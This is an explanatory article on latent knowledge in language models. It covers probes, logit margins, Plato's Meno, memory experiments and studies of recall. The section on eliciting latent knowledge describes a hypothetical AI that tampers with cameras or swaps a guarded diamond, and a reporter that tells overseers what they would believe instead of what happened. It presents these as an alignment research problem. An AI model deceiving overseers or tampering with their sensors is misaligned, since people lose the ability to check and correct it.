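# Latent Knowledge in Language Models: Questioning the Model and Reading Its Internal States

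## What latent knowledge is and the two ways of looking for it

Latent knowledge is information that a language model has but does not express in its ordinary answer to a question. People mostly judge what a model knows by what it writes, so they can underestimate it. A model may give a wrong answer even though the numbers it computes along the way encode the right one, or it may give the right answer only after someone rewords the question. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out such information.

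An investigator can look for latent knowledge by questioning the model (asking again, asking differently or giving it room to reason) or by reading its internal numbers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) calls these querying and probing. In its example, a language model was asked whether Sting, the musician, is a police officer. The model gave a high probability to "yes", while a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers picked "no". In most of the disagreements Liu and colleagues examined, either the model or the classifier was unsure, so they thought some earlier researchers were mostly wrong to take such disagreements as a sign that models lie.

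### From a question to an answer

*From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. A stack of layers then updates the lists in sequence. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the models in the study, has 36 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes numbers from earlier tokens into each token's list, so the list at the end of the question can include the information that the country is Kenya. A feed-forward step then transforms the result. This design is called a transformer, and the list of numbers for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

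All of the arithmetic uses the model's parameters, which are connection weights set during training and fixed while the model answers. GPT-3, a forerunner of the ChatGPT models, had 175 billion of them, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). The question about Kenya does not mention Africa, so if the hidden state at the end of the question carries "Africa", that information must have come from the parameters.

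After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by another table of parameters, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The program then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes this way before its final answer, and models that write one by default are called reasoning models. Each written token becomes input for the next step, so a chain of thought lets a model write down intermediate results and use them in later steps.

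Information can drop out at several points on this route. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, work this out for questions that allow only YES or NO. Write *h* for the final hidden state and *u* for the difference between the YES row and the NO row of the last table. The logit margin is then

*m* = *u* · *h* = logit(YES) − logit(NO),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. If the program always takes the higher-scoring answer, it prints YES when *m* is above zero and NO when it is below. Zero is the decision threshold, the value of the margin at which the answer switches. Whatever in *h* leaves *u* · *h* unchanged has no influence on the answer, and everything about *m* except its sign disappears when the answer appears on the screen. It follows that nobody can predict the truth better from the answer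 than from the margin, or better from the margin than from the hidden state.

Each layer of a language model is a fixed function of the one before it, so in a strict sense the text of the question already contains all the information in the hidden states. The layers make that information easier to extract. Villuri and colleagues therefore say that a model knows something to the degree that a simple linear formula can predict it from a hidden state, and expresses it to the degree that someone can predict it from the model's answer.

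### A model that always answers YES

Suppose a model must judge six statements, three true and three false. The figures here are invented.

| Statement | True? | Logit margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi is in Kenya | yes | 5.0 | YES |
| Copper conducts electricity | yes | 4.0 | YES |
| Whales breathe air | yes | 2.5 | YES |
| Spiders have six legs | no | 3.0 | YES |
| Oslo is in Sweden | no | 1.5 | YES |
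| Iron floats on water | no | 1.0 | YES |

The answers in the last column give no information about which statements are true, but the margins give a good deal. This is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true one has the larger margin in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The exception is the true statement about whales, which has a smaller margin than the false one about spiders. Moving the decision threshold from 0 to 2 would make five of the six answers correct without changing anything else in the model, but choosing the new threshold requires a few statements with known answers.

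Repeated questioning could also reveal some of this. If the program chooses its answer at random according to the two probabilities, a margin of *m* produces YES with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵐ). That is about 99% for Nairobi and 73% for the floating iron, so asking each question a hundred times would produce about one NO for Nairobi and 27 for the floating iron. The distinction between questioning a model and reading it is therefore less sharp than it looks, and the margin is more or less a borderline case.

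Real models behave like the invented one. Villuri and colleagues found a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, though the valid conclusions still ranked higher by margin. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) deals with models that answer yes when asked if they approve of an action and also when asked if they oppose it.

The margin can also fail. Even if the six margins had shown no pattern, the hidden states might still have held one in numbers that the *u* · *h* sum ignores or cancels out. Looking for it there requires a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as truth, from hidden states. The common kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds the results, as the margin does. But the model's own training fixed *u*, whereas a researcher fits the probe's weights to statements already known to be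 true or false. This gives the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because it was trained on labelled examples of the task and the model answering the question usually was not. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own results.

Villuri and colleagues diagnose failures by comparing the answer, the margin and the probe. If the margin ranks well but the answers are useless, the threshold is off, and better prompting or a simple correction should fix the answers. If only the probe ranks well, the output step is not using something the model has computed, and recovering it requires access to the hidden states. If the probe finds nothing either, they conclude that internal access would recover nothing, at least with a linear probe, though a more elaborate classifier might succeed.

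### Stored, active and used

The claim that a model "knows" Kenya is in Africa can mean that its parameters store the fact, that its hidden states represent the fact while it processes a particular question, or that its answer depends on the fact. Each meaning requires different evidence, and many disputes about what models know seem to come from confusing them.

Storing a fact in the parameters is also called encoding, while producing it when asked is called recall. One way to test for encoding is to ask the same question many times. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 randomly sampled answers gives the term's correct database identifier. One correct answer in 50 is meaningful there because a long code is hard to guess. The same rule would not work for yes-or-no questions, since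 random guessing would almost certainly produce at least one correct answer.

Whether a model stores a fact may depend on the kind of task. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that a fact a model learns through one kind of task often fails to appear on another, and that different tasks use different sets of parameters for the same fact. They also attribute part of the benefit of a chain of thought to its use of parameters that the question alone doesn't activate.

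Probes test whether the fact is active. *MechELK* (2026) says a model has latent knowledge of a fact if, at some layer, some linear formula scores the hidden state for the true answer above the hidden states for all the alternatives, regardless of what the model then outputs. Read literally, this definition is far too easy to satisfy because it allows a new formula for every fact. With thousands of numbers to weight and only a handful of candidate answers, some choice of weights will almost always put the true answer on top, and another choice would do the same for a false one. The definition becomes a meaningful test only if one formula has to work across many facts, including facts not used to fit it.

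A fact can be active in a model without affecting its answer. Liu and colleagues warn that whether a probe succeeds or fails does not show whether the model uses the feature. Wei and colleagues accordingly separate recording a hidden state, which copies the numbers without changing them, from intervening on it, which changes the numbers at one layer and lets the remaining layers compute from the result. If an edit changes the answer from "Africa" to "Asia", and random edits of the same size do not, then the answer depended on what the edit altered.

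Because lucky guesses on open questions are rare, a correct answer normally shows that the model's parameters contain the fact, that the question's wording brought it into the hidden state, and that the output step used it. A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The parameters may lack the fact, the wording may have failed to retrieve it, or the hidden state may carry it without the output step using it.

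### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worried that training itself could also produce a gap between what a model knows and what it answers. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center, which works on how to make AI systems do what people intend, and the problem is now known by the report's title.

In the story, a diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates the vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People judge how good such videos look, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video looks best.

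Some actions would produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe. One sequence might swap the diamond for a convincing copy, and another might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted video would look flawless, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. This is the latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues want to extract. More cameras would help for a while, but the researchers did not want to depend on an ever-growing set of sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

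The starting proposal is to ask the predictor what happened. Engineers add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy scenes, where people can tell with confidence what happened, and hope it keeps answering correctly in scenes that people cannot follow.

This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator looks up where the predictor represents the diamond as being and puts that into human terms. For example, it might check what the predictor represents at each point in space and convert "no diamond at any point in this room" into "no". The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment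 Research Center, illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

Training gives the translator no advantage over the simulator, because it uses only their answers. It adjusts the reporter to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the human labels across all the training scenes. On every scene that people label correctly, both reporters give the same answer as the label, so their loss is the same. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the translator, which gives the true answer.

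Harder training data would rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. Someone could tamper with the vault on purpose, in ways that would fool an onlooker, and then label the scenes truthfully. This would rule out a reporter that imitates the onlooker, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts, which would still miss an attack based on a physical principle people have never discovered. Penalising complicated reporters might also help, because a reporter that simulates a person has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while one that translates what the predictor knows needs only something like a dictionary. But if the predictor represents the world in a sufficiently large and foreign way, the dictionary becomes so large that simulating a person is simpler.

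The center then offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes to proposals that got past the counterexamples known at the time, though this fell short of solving the problem. One proposal used the two-worlds example directly and rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The reply was that a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to vary its answers among the stories that fit the video. In the original report, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

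Most disagreement is about the argument's focus on the "worst case". The argument shows that a human simulator is possible, but not how often training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible on its face that training would naturally lead to translation, since the predictor already understands the scene, but they don't rely on this. Someone who expects training to find the easy solution, and expects that solution to be honest, can accept all of their reasoning and worry much less.

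The story applies to language models with little change. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies it to a chatbot trained on questions with error-free answers, and argues that nothing in this training favors telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, still set up the problem with the same pair of reporters, and cite probe studies as evidence that the gap is real. Those studies help show whether a model's states can carry truths that its answers omit. They provide less evidence about why the answers omit those truths, including whether training has turned the model into a simulator of its questioners.

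Reading the hidden states doesn't solve this problem by itself either. The reporter in the vault example had access to the predictor's internal computation and could still end up simulating a person. A probe can fail in much the same way. If researchers train it only on statements that people judge correctly, "this is true" and "people believe this" fit the labels equally well, and researchers can't tell which one the probe has found from a high score on more statements of the same kind.

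## Philosophical and psychological accounts of knowing before explicit reasoning

The idea that someone can have an answer before being able to state it is much older than computers, and so is the suspicion that the questioner supplied the answer. The best-known case is in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, written around 385 BCE (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Meno, a young aristocrat, has tried three times to define virtue and failed. He objects that the search is hopeless, because someone who doesn't know what virtue is can't know what to look for and wouldn't recognise it on finding it. Socrates answers that the soul learned everything before this life, so learning is really recollection. Meno asks him to show this, and Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who speaks Greek but has never been taught geometry.

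### The boy and the square

Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet, and the boy works out that its area is four square feet. Socrates then asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area, eight square feet, would be. The boy says that they would clearly be twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws that square, which contains four copies of the original, and the boy sees that its area is 16 square feet, four times the original area instead of twice.

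Since an area of 8 lies between 4 and 16, the side must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. The boy tries three. But three times three is nine, and now he says he doesn't know. Socrates tells Meno this is progress. The boy didn't know at the start either, but he thought he did, and would cheerfully have given the wrong answer in front of many people. Socrates compares the effect of his questions to the numbing shock of a torpedo, a kind of electric ray.

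Then Socrates adds three more two-foot squares to the original to make a large square with sides of four feet. He draws a diagonal across each small square so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square of area 4 in half, so the tilted square consists of four halves of area 2 and has an area of 8. Its side is the diagonal of the original square.

In modern notation that side is √8, or about 2.83 feet, and no fraction equals it exactly, so the boy could have gone on guessing lengths forever without finding it. Plato seems to have allowed for this, because just before the boy gives up, Socrates tells him he can point to the line if he would rather not calculate its length.

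In Plato's account, the boy had true opinions in him all along, and Socrates' questions have only just stirred them up, "like a dream". Socrates doesn't claim that the boy now knows the theorem, but says he would eventually understand it as exactly as anyone if people kept asking him the same things in different ways.

Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates explains what the boy still lacks. A guide who has the right opinion about the road to Larisa, but has never been there, will get travellers to the town just as well as a guide who knows the way. So one successful journey can't show which kind of guide they hired. The difference, according to Plato, is that true opinions escape from the mind unless they are tied down, like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless somebody fastened them. Reasoning ties a true opinion down and turns it into knowledge.

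Translators disagree about what ties down a true opinion. Lamb has "causal reasoning". The version that Haslanger, in *Text Analysis Presentation*, set for her ancient philosophy class at MIT has "an account of the reason why". Vlastos (1965), in *Anamnesis in the Meno*, prefers "working out the reason", because the premises of a proof don't cause its conclusion the way a spark causes a fire. For the boy, working out the reason would mean seeing why the square on the diagonal of any square must have twice the area of the original. He couldn't learn this by looking harder at the diagram in the sand. Vlastos points out that no Greek mathematician would have offered the look of a diagram as a reason in a proof.

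### Did Socrates supply the answer?

Socrates says repeatedly that he is only asking questions. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the premises of his argument, including that nobody told the boy what to say during the questioning. Critics mostly attack that premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008), sceptics think the questions implicitly give the boy the right answers, and the scene has remained famous more as a feat of teaching than as an argument for recollection. The sceptics have a good case, because Socrates draws the diagonals himself, and after that the boy mostly says "yes" and gives a few small numbers.

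Some details in the text support the other side. When Socrates first asks how large the tilted square is, the boy says he doesn't understand, although the answer is on the ground in front of him. He gets it only after counting the halves. He also agrees to false suggestions. Socrates had earlier asked, in the same leading way, whether the eight-foot square comes from the four-foot line, and the boy said yes until he multiplied and saw that it couldn't. So his "yes" is weak evidence of anything, but he could use arithmetic to reject a suggestion, even one he had already accepted.

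Vlastos adds that a suggestion in a question has a different logical status from something a person learns through the senses, presumably because the boy still has to judge whether it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* concedes that Socrates asks leading questions and at one point even shows the answer in the form of a question. On this reading, it matters more that the boy works through the reasoning and sees that the unexpected answer follows from what he already believed.

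These replies seem right that the boy could check a solution, but they are much less convincing on whether he could find one. He could follow an argument and test each step against what he believed. Nothing suggests that he would have thought of the hard part, which was cutting the squares from corner to corner. A better experiment would have included a second questioner who led a similar boy just as smoothly towards a wrong line. If that boy also agreed, the first boy's agreement with Socrates would be weak evidence that he knew the answer. The same doubt applies to ChatGPT, which researchers have since given the boy's problem.

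### A stored answer, a disposition or an ability

Before the questions started, the boy may have had a stored answer, in the way that people know their phone number while thinking of something else. Or he may have had only a disposition to give this particular answer when suitably prompted, even though he had never recorded it. Hardly anyone has considered whether a piano weighs more than a teapot, for example, yet people would say yes at once. He may also have had an ability to work the answer out. Someone who can multiply can work out that 37 × 24 is 888, but it would be odd to say that 888 had been in them all along.

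At the end of the geometry lesson, Plato has Socrates infer that the truth of all things is always in the soul, which sounds as if the soul stores knowledge. Vlastos rejects this reading. He argues that Plato never uses an expression like "latent knowledge" for recollection, and that several translations make Socrates contradict himself by having the boy already possess the knowledge that Socrates has just said he lacks. On Vlastos's reading, the soul learned everything once and then lost that knowledge, but kept the ability to recover it. Having the truth in us then means knowing some things and being able to see what follows from what, so that we can go on learning without a fixed limit. Vlastos thinks that working out 13 + 7 = 20 would also illustrate recollection, though less well, and most people would call that an ability.

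The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy more readily interprets the Meno as describing innate ideas. Socrates says that the boy's soul has always been in a state of having learned, which implies that it never did the learning at any particular time. He doesn't vouch for the details, and insists only that people are better and braver if they believe they can find out what they don't know.

Augustine made a simpler objection in *On the Trinity* (early fifth century). Nearly everyone could answer as the boy did if questioned skilfully enough, but geometers are so rare that these people can't all have been geometers in a former life. He preferred to think that the mind is by nature able to see such truths, as the eye sees what is near it in the light. He also asked why questioning works only for things that people can reason out. No series of questions will get a person to describe a town he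 has never seen or heard about. If the boy had been remembering an earlier life, there would be no reason for this limit.

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes having knowledge from using it by describing three senses in which someone can be "a knower". Any human being is a knower because humans are by nature able to learn. A man who has learned grammar is a knower because he can use it whenever he wants, unless something external prevents him. A man who is now recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. The untaught person learns grammar through instruction, which changes him. The grammarian who begins to read is only using knowledge he already has, and Aristotle thinks it is wrong to call this an alteration, just as it would be wrong to say that a builder is altered when he builds. He adds that whatever brings about this step should be called something other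 than teaching.

This gives a usable criterion for distinguishing knowledge from a mere capacity to acquire it. A person has knowledge if he can exercise it at will. Meno's boy doesn't meet this criterion, because he can't produce the theorem when he likes and needed a long conversation and someone else's drawing to reach it once. Aristotle would presumably say that the boy was learning, though Socrates called it recollecting. The criterion is strict, however, and it handles forgetting badly. A man who can't think of a name at noon but remembers it at one o'clock couldn't exercise his knowledge at will in between, yet he remembered the name without being taught it again.

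Augustine came closer to describing this case. He distinguishes not knowing oneself from not thinking of oneself, and gives the example of a scholar who is busy with medicine. Nobody would call the scholar ignorant of grammar just because he isn't thinking of it. Later he says it would be absurd to claim that a musician who is thinking about geometry knows music but doesn't understand it at the moment. For Augustine, the musician's knowledge is in a kind of storage, and thinking brings it into the mind's view. He adds that we somehow don't know that we know things we haven't thought about for a long time and can think of only when something reminds us. This passage comes about as close as any by the older writers to describing a stored answer that ordinary questioning would miss.

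Leibniz discussed the boy in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to John Locke. Locke had argued that people would be aware of any principles in their minds from birth and would agree to them, but small children can't even make sense of "whatever is, is". He also rejected the defense that people are born with the capacity to agree to such principles once they understand them, because every truth that anybody can learn would then count as innate. Leibniz answered that arithmetic and geometry are in us "virtually". In a passage that Vlastos quotes, he says that we can find them by attending to what we already have in mind and putting it in order, without relying on experience or on what others tell us, and he credits Plato with having shown this.

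To answer Locke's objection, Leibniz explains the word "virtually" with the example of a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules out of any block that is large enough, but if the veins in one block already trace his outline, that block has a tendency towards Hercules that others lack, even though somebody still has to carve it. Virtual knowledge is a disposition of this kind, more than a bare capacity but less than a fully formed thought. Leibniz also allowed for unconscious thoughts and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for inborn ways of reasoning that nobody need have as thoughts at all. He thought something of this kind was necessary to explain how the boy, after seeing a few squares in the sand, comes to know that the relation must hold for every possible square.

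John Henry Newman, then an Anglican priest at Oxford, distinguished reasoning from the analysis of reasoning in "Implicit and Explicit Reason", a sermon he preached there in 1840. He said that everyone has reasons but not everyone can give them. His example is a climber on a steep cliff who finds each hold by quickness and practice, follows no rule, and couldn't teach the route to anyone else. Newman thought that reasoning, like the climb, is complete without an explanation. Analyzing it afterward makes the person aware of having reasoned but doesn't make the conclusion correct, and people who believe something on good grounds often give poor ones when asked.

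Newman disagrees here with Plato, who holds in the *Meno* that an opinion becomes knowledge only when its owner can work out the reason for it. For Newman, the implicit reasoning may already be as good as it will ever be, and a person who tries to spell it out may get it wrong. The climber clearly has an ability. The encyclopedia entry *Innate Ideas, Nativism* makes a similar point about logic. Normal people can reason in accordance with its laws, but few can state those laws or would even recognise them on paper.

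### Experiments on human memory

Psychologists in the 1960s found ways to test some of this. Unlike Socrates, they could decide what went into a person's memory, or at least check afterwards whether a piece of information had been there.

Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone (1966), in "Availability versus accessibility of information in memory for words", gave several hundred high-school students lists of 12, 24 or 48 words to remember. The words came in groups of one, two or four, each under a category name. For example, a student might hear "cow" and "rat" listed as four-footed animals. The students knew they did not have to remember the category names. Afterwards, some wrote down the words they could remember on a blank sheet, while others did so on a sheet printed with the category names.

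Students given the category names recalled more words than students who started with a blank sheet. The advantage was largest for long lists with few words per category. When the second group later received the names, they wrote down words they had missed the first time. They had seen nothing new except the names, so most of these words must have been in memory during the first test. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible, roughly meaning that encoding had succeeded and recall had failed.

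Students who remembered at least one word from a category remembered about as many of the others whether or not they were given the category names. The students with blank sheets recalled fewer words because they missed whole categories. This kind of forgetting seems to be a loss of access to a category, while the words within it stay organized in memory.

Joseph Hart (1965) tested whether people can tell that something is in their memory when they can't recall it. In "Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience" he asked students general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they failed to answer, he asked whether they felt that they knew the answer and would recognise it. He then gave them a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In his first experiment, they chose correctly on about three-quarters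 of the questions they had felt they knew the answer to, and on a little over 40% of the others.

The feeling was therefore informative, but far from perfect. People did better than chance even on questions where they had no such feeling, so they sometimes had knowledge they didn't know they had, as Augustine described. Some of this success may have come from ruling out silly options. Hart suggested that people have a monitor that checks whether an item is in memory before they spend time searching for it.

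Roger Brown and David McNeill (1966) studied the more vivid state in which a word is on the tip of the tongue. They read definitions of rare words to Harvard and Radcliffe students, such as "a navigational instrument for measuring the height of the sun and stars at sea". Students who felt they were about to get the word wrote down what they could about it. They guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. They also listed other words that had come to mind. For "sextant", these included "secant" and "sexton", which sound like it, and "compass", which is related in meaning. About half of the similar-sounding words had the right number of syllables, compared with about a fifth of the words that were similar only in meaning.

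This is better evidence than the feeling alone that the students had partly retrieved the word. The definition of a sextant gives no hint that the word begins with S or has two syllables, so the students must have got these details from memory. The comparison with words of similar meaning makes it unlikely that they were just guessing from what English words tend to look like. Evidently, some properties of a stored answer can be available before the whole answer is.

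Lynne Reder (1987) found further evidence against Hart's monitor. She showed people general-knowledge questions in a game-show format. Some had to answer, and others only had to judge, as fast as they could, whether they would be able to. The judgments came faster than the answers, so people can't have been making them by finding the answer first. The judgments were also reasonably accurate, which is consistent with a monitor. But people who had recently seen a few words from a question, such as "golf" and "par", were more likely to think they could answer it and no more likely to succeed.

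Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) used arithmetic to separate familiarity with the question from knowledge of the answer more cleanly. People practised multi-digit problems, some of them many times, and on each trial had less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and calculating it. After enough practice with a problem, they rightly chose to recall. The experimenters then kept the two familiar numbers but changed the operation, such as from multiplication to addition. People had no memorised answer to the new problem, but they chose recall about as often as if they had one, because they were judging how familiar the problem looked.

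Asher Koriat (1993) agreed that people cannot directly inspect what is in their memory, but thought that the feeling of knowing comes from trying to retrieve it. People recall some fragments, and infer that they know the rest from how much they recall and how easily. He had people memorise strings of four letters, report as many as they could, and rate their chance of recognising the full string. The ratings rose with the number of letters they reported, including wrong ones.

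On this view, the feeling is usually reliable only because the fragments usually are. Most of the letters that Koriat's subjects produced were correct. He later tried questions to which people tend to give the same wrong answer, like "What is the capital of Australia?", where "Sydney" comes quickly to mind. People could feel strongly that they knew the answer to such questions and then do badly on the recognition test.

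Reder and Koriat probably both described something real. A judgment made in under a second leaves little time for fragments of the answer to come to mind, but a person who has searched memory for a long time can hardly ignore them. Either way, people infer "I know this" from clues, so someone else can lead them to the same conclusion by supplying the clues without the knowledge.

### Whether a question reveals, prompts or creates the answer

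A question reveals an answer if the person could have given it without help from the question. It prompts an answer if it contains a cue that lets the person recall something they had stored but couldn't retrieve unaided, as the category names did. It creates an answer if it gives the answer away or sets off reasoning that produces it for the first time. A correct reply looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires a comparison.

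The most useful comparison is with someone who can't have the information. A student who never heard Tulving and Pearlstone's list would still sometimes write "cow" under "four-footed animal", so only recall above that rate is evidence of memory. This comparison is harder to make for geometry, because almost anyone can work it out, and it would be difficult to find a person who lacks the ability but can still hold the conversation. The second questioner, who leads the boy to a wrong line, therefore provides another comparison.

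Augustine's remark about what questions can't bring out suggests testing for stored knowledge with arbitrary facts, such as which words were on a list, because reasoning alone can't produce them. If a person gives such a fact, and the question didn't contain it or make it easy to guess, then it was stored. A correct proof is much weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because the person may have built it on the spot.

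An investigator can also ask for part of the answer before revealing anything that would give away the whole. Brown and McNeill did this by asking for a word's first letter. The method works when the answer has parts that the question doesn't hint at, but it fails when the answer is just yes or no.

Plato's own test is to ask the same question many times in different forms and see whether the answer stays the same. This catches lucky guesses and opinions that drift, but a boy who gets the tenth version right may have learned the answer from the first nine. Language models mostly avoid this problem, because their parameters stay fixed and an investigator can ask each question in an empty conversation. However, the wording of a single prompt can still supply the answer, as sceptics complain that Socrates' questions did.

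Researchers can also ask people whether they know an answer, and Hart showed that the replies are informative to some degree. Reder's experiments suggest that this method needs a control in which the question is familiar but the person doesn't know the answer. If Newman was right, asking people to explain an answer has a different weakness. A good explanation shows that they can now give a reason, but they may have reached the answer another way, and someone who can't explain an answer at all may still have reasoned well.

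## Evidence from questioning: rewording, context and time to think

Someone who can only question a model can still vary the wording, the text that comes before the question, and whether the model writes out its reasoning first. Questioning is often the only way to study the strongest commercial models, because their owners don't publish the parameters. But when a changed question gets a better answer, the change may have brought out something the model had stored, or it may have supplied part of the answer, as critics say Socrates did with his questions.

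### ChatGPT and the doubled square

In 2025 Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides, who study mathematics education, gave ChatGPT-4 the boy's problem from the *Meno*. They first imitated Socrates' questions and later added mistakes, objections and new versions of the problem. According to the University of Cambridge, where Stylianides is a professor, they expected ChatGPT to reproduce the solution with the diagonal because Plato's text is so well known. Instead, it gave an algebraic answer, multiplying the side of the square by √2.

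The researchers couldn't get ChatGPT to make the boy's mistake of doubling the side. It kept to algebra even when they complained that its answer was only an approximation, and described the square on the diagonal only after they wrote that they were disappointed not to have an "elegant and exact" answer. Yet when they asked directly about Plato's dialogue, its replies showed that it had the classical solution. This is a mild case of latent knowledge, because its first, algebraic answer was also right. The diagonal of a two-foot square is 2 × √2 feet long, so both methods lead to the same line.

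The American Mathematical Society's *Tony’s Take October 2025* (2025), a column by the mathematician Tony Phillips, describes the next test. Marco and Stylianides asked for a rectangle with twice the area of a 2 × 3 rectangle and the same proportions. ChatGPT again multiplied the sides by √2. When they asked whether the diagonal method could be adapted, it correctly replied that the diagonal of a rectangle doesn't work, but wrongly concluded that there was no geometrical solution. Repeating Socrates' drawing with four 2 × 3 rectangles gives a figure with the right area, 12, but it is a diamond, not a rectangle. A geometrical solution is to draw a square on each of two adjoining sides of the original rectangle and use the diagonals of those squares as the new sides. Their lengths are √8 and √18, and √8 × √18 = 12.

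Marco thought the chance that this false claim came from ChatGPT's training text was "vanishingly small", and concluded that ChatGPT was improvising from the earlier conversation about the square. Phillips interprets most of the same answers as recall. He thinks ChatGPT recalled √2 at once and the diagonal after some prompting, and failed on the rectangle because it couldn't find a geometrical solution in its training data. He agrees that the last problem was different. By then the researchers had explained the rectangle construction, and ChatGPT used the same technique to double an equilateral triangle.

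One conversation isn't enough to decide between these readings. A false sentence may be new even if the model assembled it from things it remembered, such as the importance of the diagonal in doubling problems. By the time the conversation reached the triangle, the text the model was processing also included the researchers' explanation. And because the program normally draws its words at random, another run might have begun with the diagonal. Marco and Stylianides warn against reading too much into the results. A firmer test would be to ask the same question many times in fresh conversations, with and without the complaint about elegance, and to include some complaints that hint at a wrong method.

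### What a model has stored and what it can produce

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment of this kind on facts. They wanted to know whether a model gives a wrong answer because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because the question fails to retrieve it (a lost key).

In the WikiProfile test set, a fact links two things in the order in which a Wikipedia page mentions them. For example, one page says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the thing mentioned second, which here is the bassist's name. A reverse question gives the bassist's name and asks for the band.

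To test encoding, the researchers recreate the setting in which the model probably met the fact during training. They give it the Wikipedia text up to the words just before "Bobby Paterson" and have it continue, or they give it nearly the same text followed by the direct question. The model answers each question eight times, and the grade for a question *q* is

*g*(*q*) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

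which leaves out the few replies that are too vague to mark. A model encodes a fact if the grade is above 0.5 for at least one of these two tasks. It knows the fact if the grade is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, which are the direct question and the reverse question in two wordings each. The ordinary questions come without the Wikipedia text.

Requiring a majority makes this a stricter test of storage than requiring one correct answer in 50. When they test encoding, Calderon and colleagues also turn off "thinking", their term for any reasoning text before the answer, so that they don't count a fact as stored if the model reasoned its way to it. They test knowing both with and without thinking. This gives five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for four of the 13 models.

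| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

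WikiProfile has 2,150 facts with ten questions each, four of them multiple-choice, and the whole experiment produced about 4.5 million answers. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed on about a third. Among facts that a model had encoded but didn't know directly, the models with built-in reasoning knew 40–65% when they could think first. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

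Part of the difference between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but knows it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing any question about a rare fact and a 95% chance for a popular one, with or without the Wikipedia text, and that the results were independent. It would encode 96% of the rare facts and almost 100% of the popular ones, but know only 41% of the rare facts and 81% of the popular ones. Real answers to related questions aren't independent, so the true effect must be smaller. Still, the gap in this hypothetical case would look like a recall problem that is worst for rare facts, even though no question about a given fact was harder than the others.

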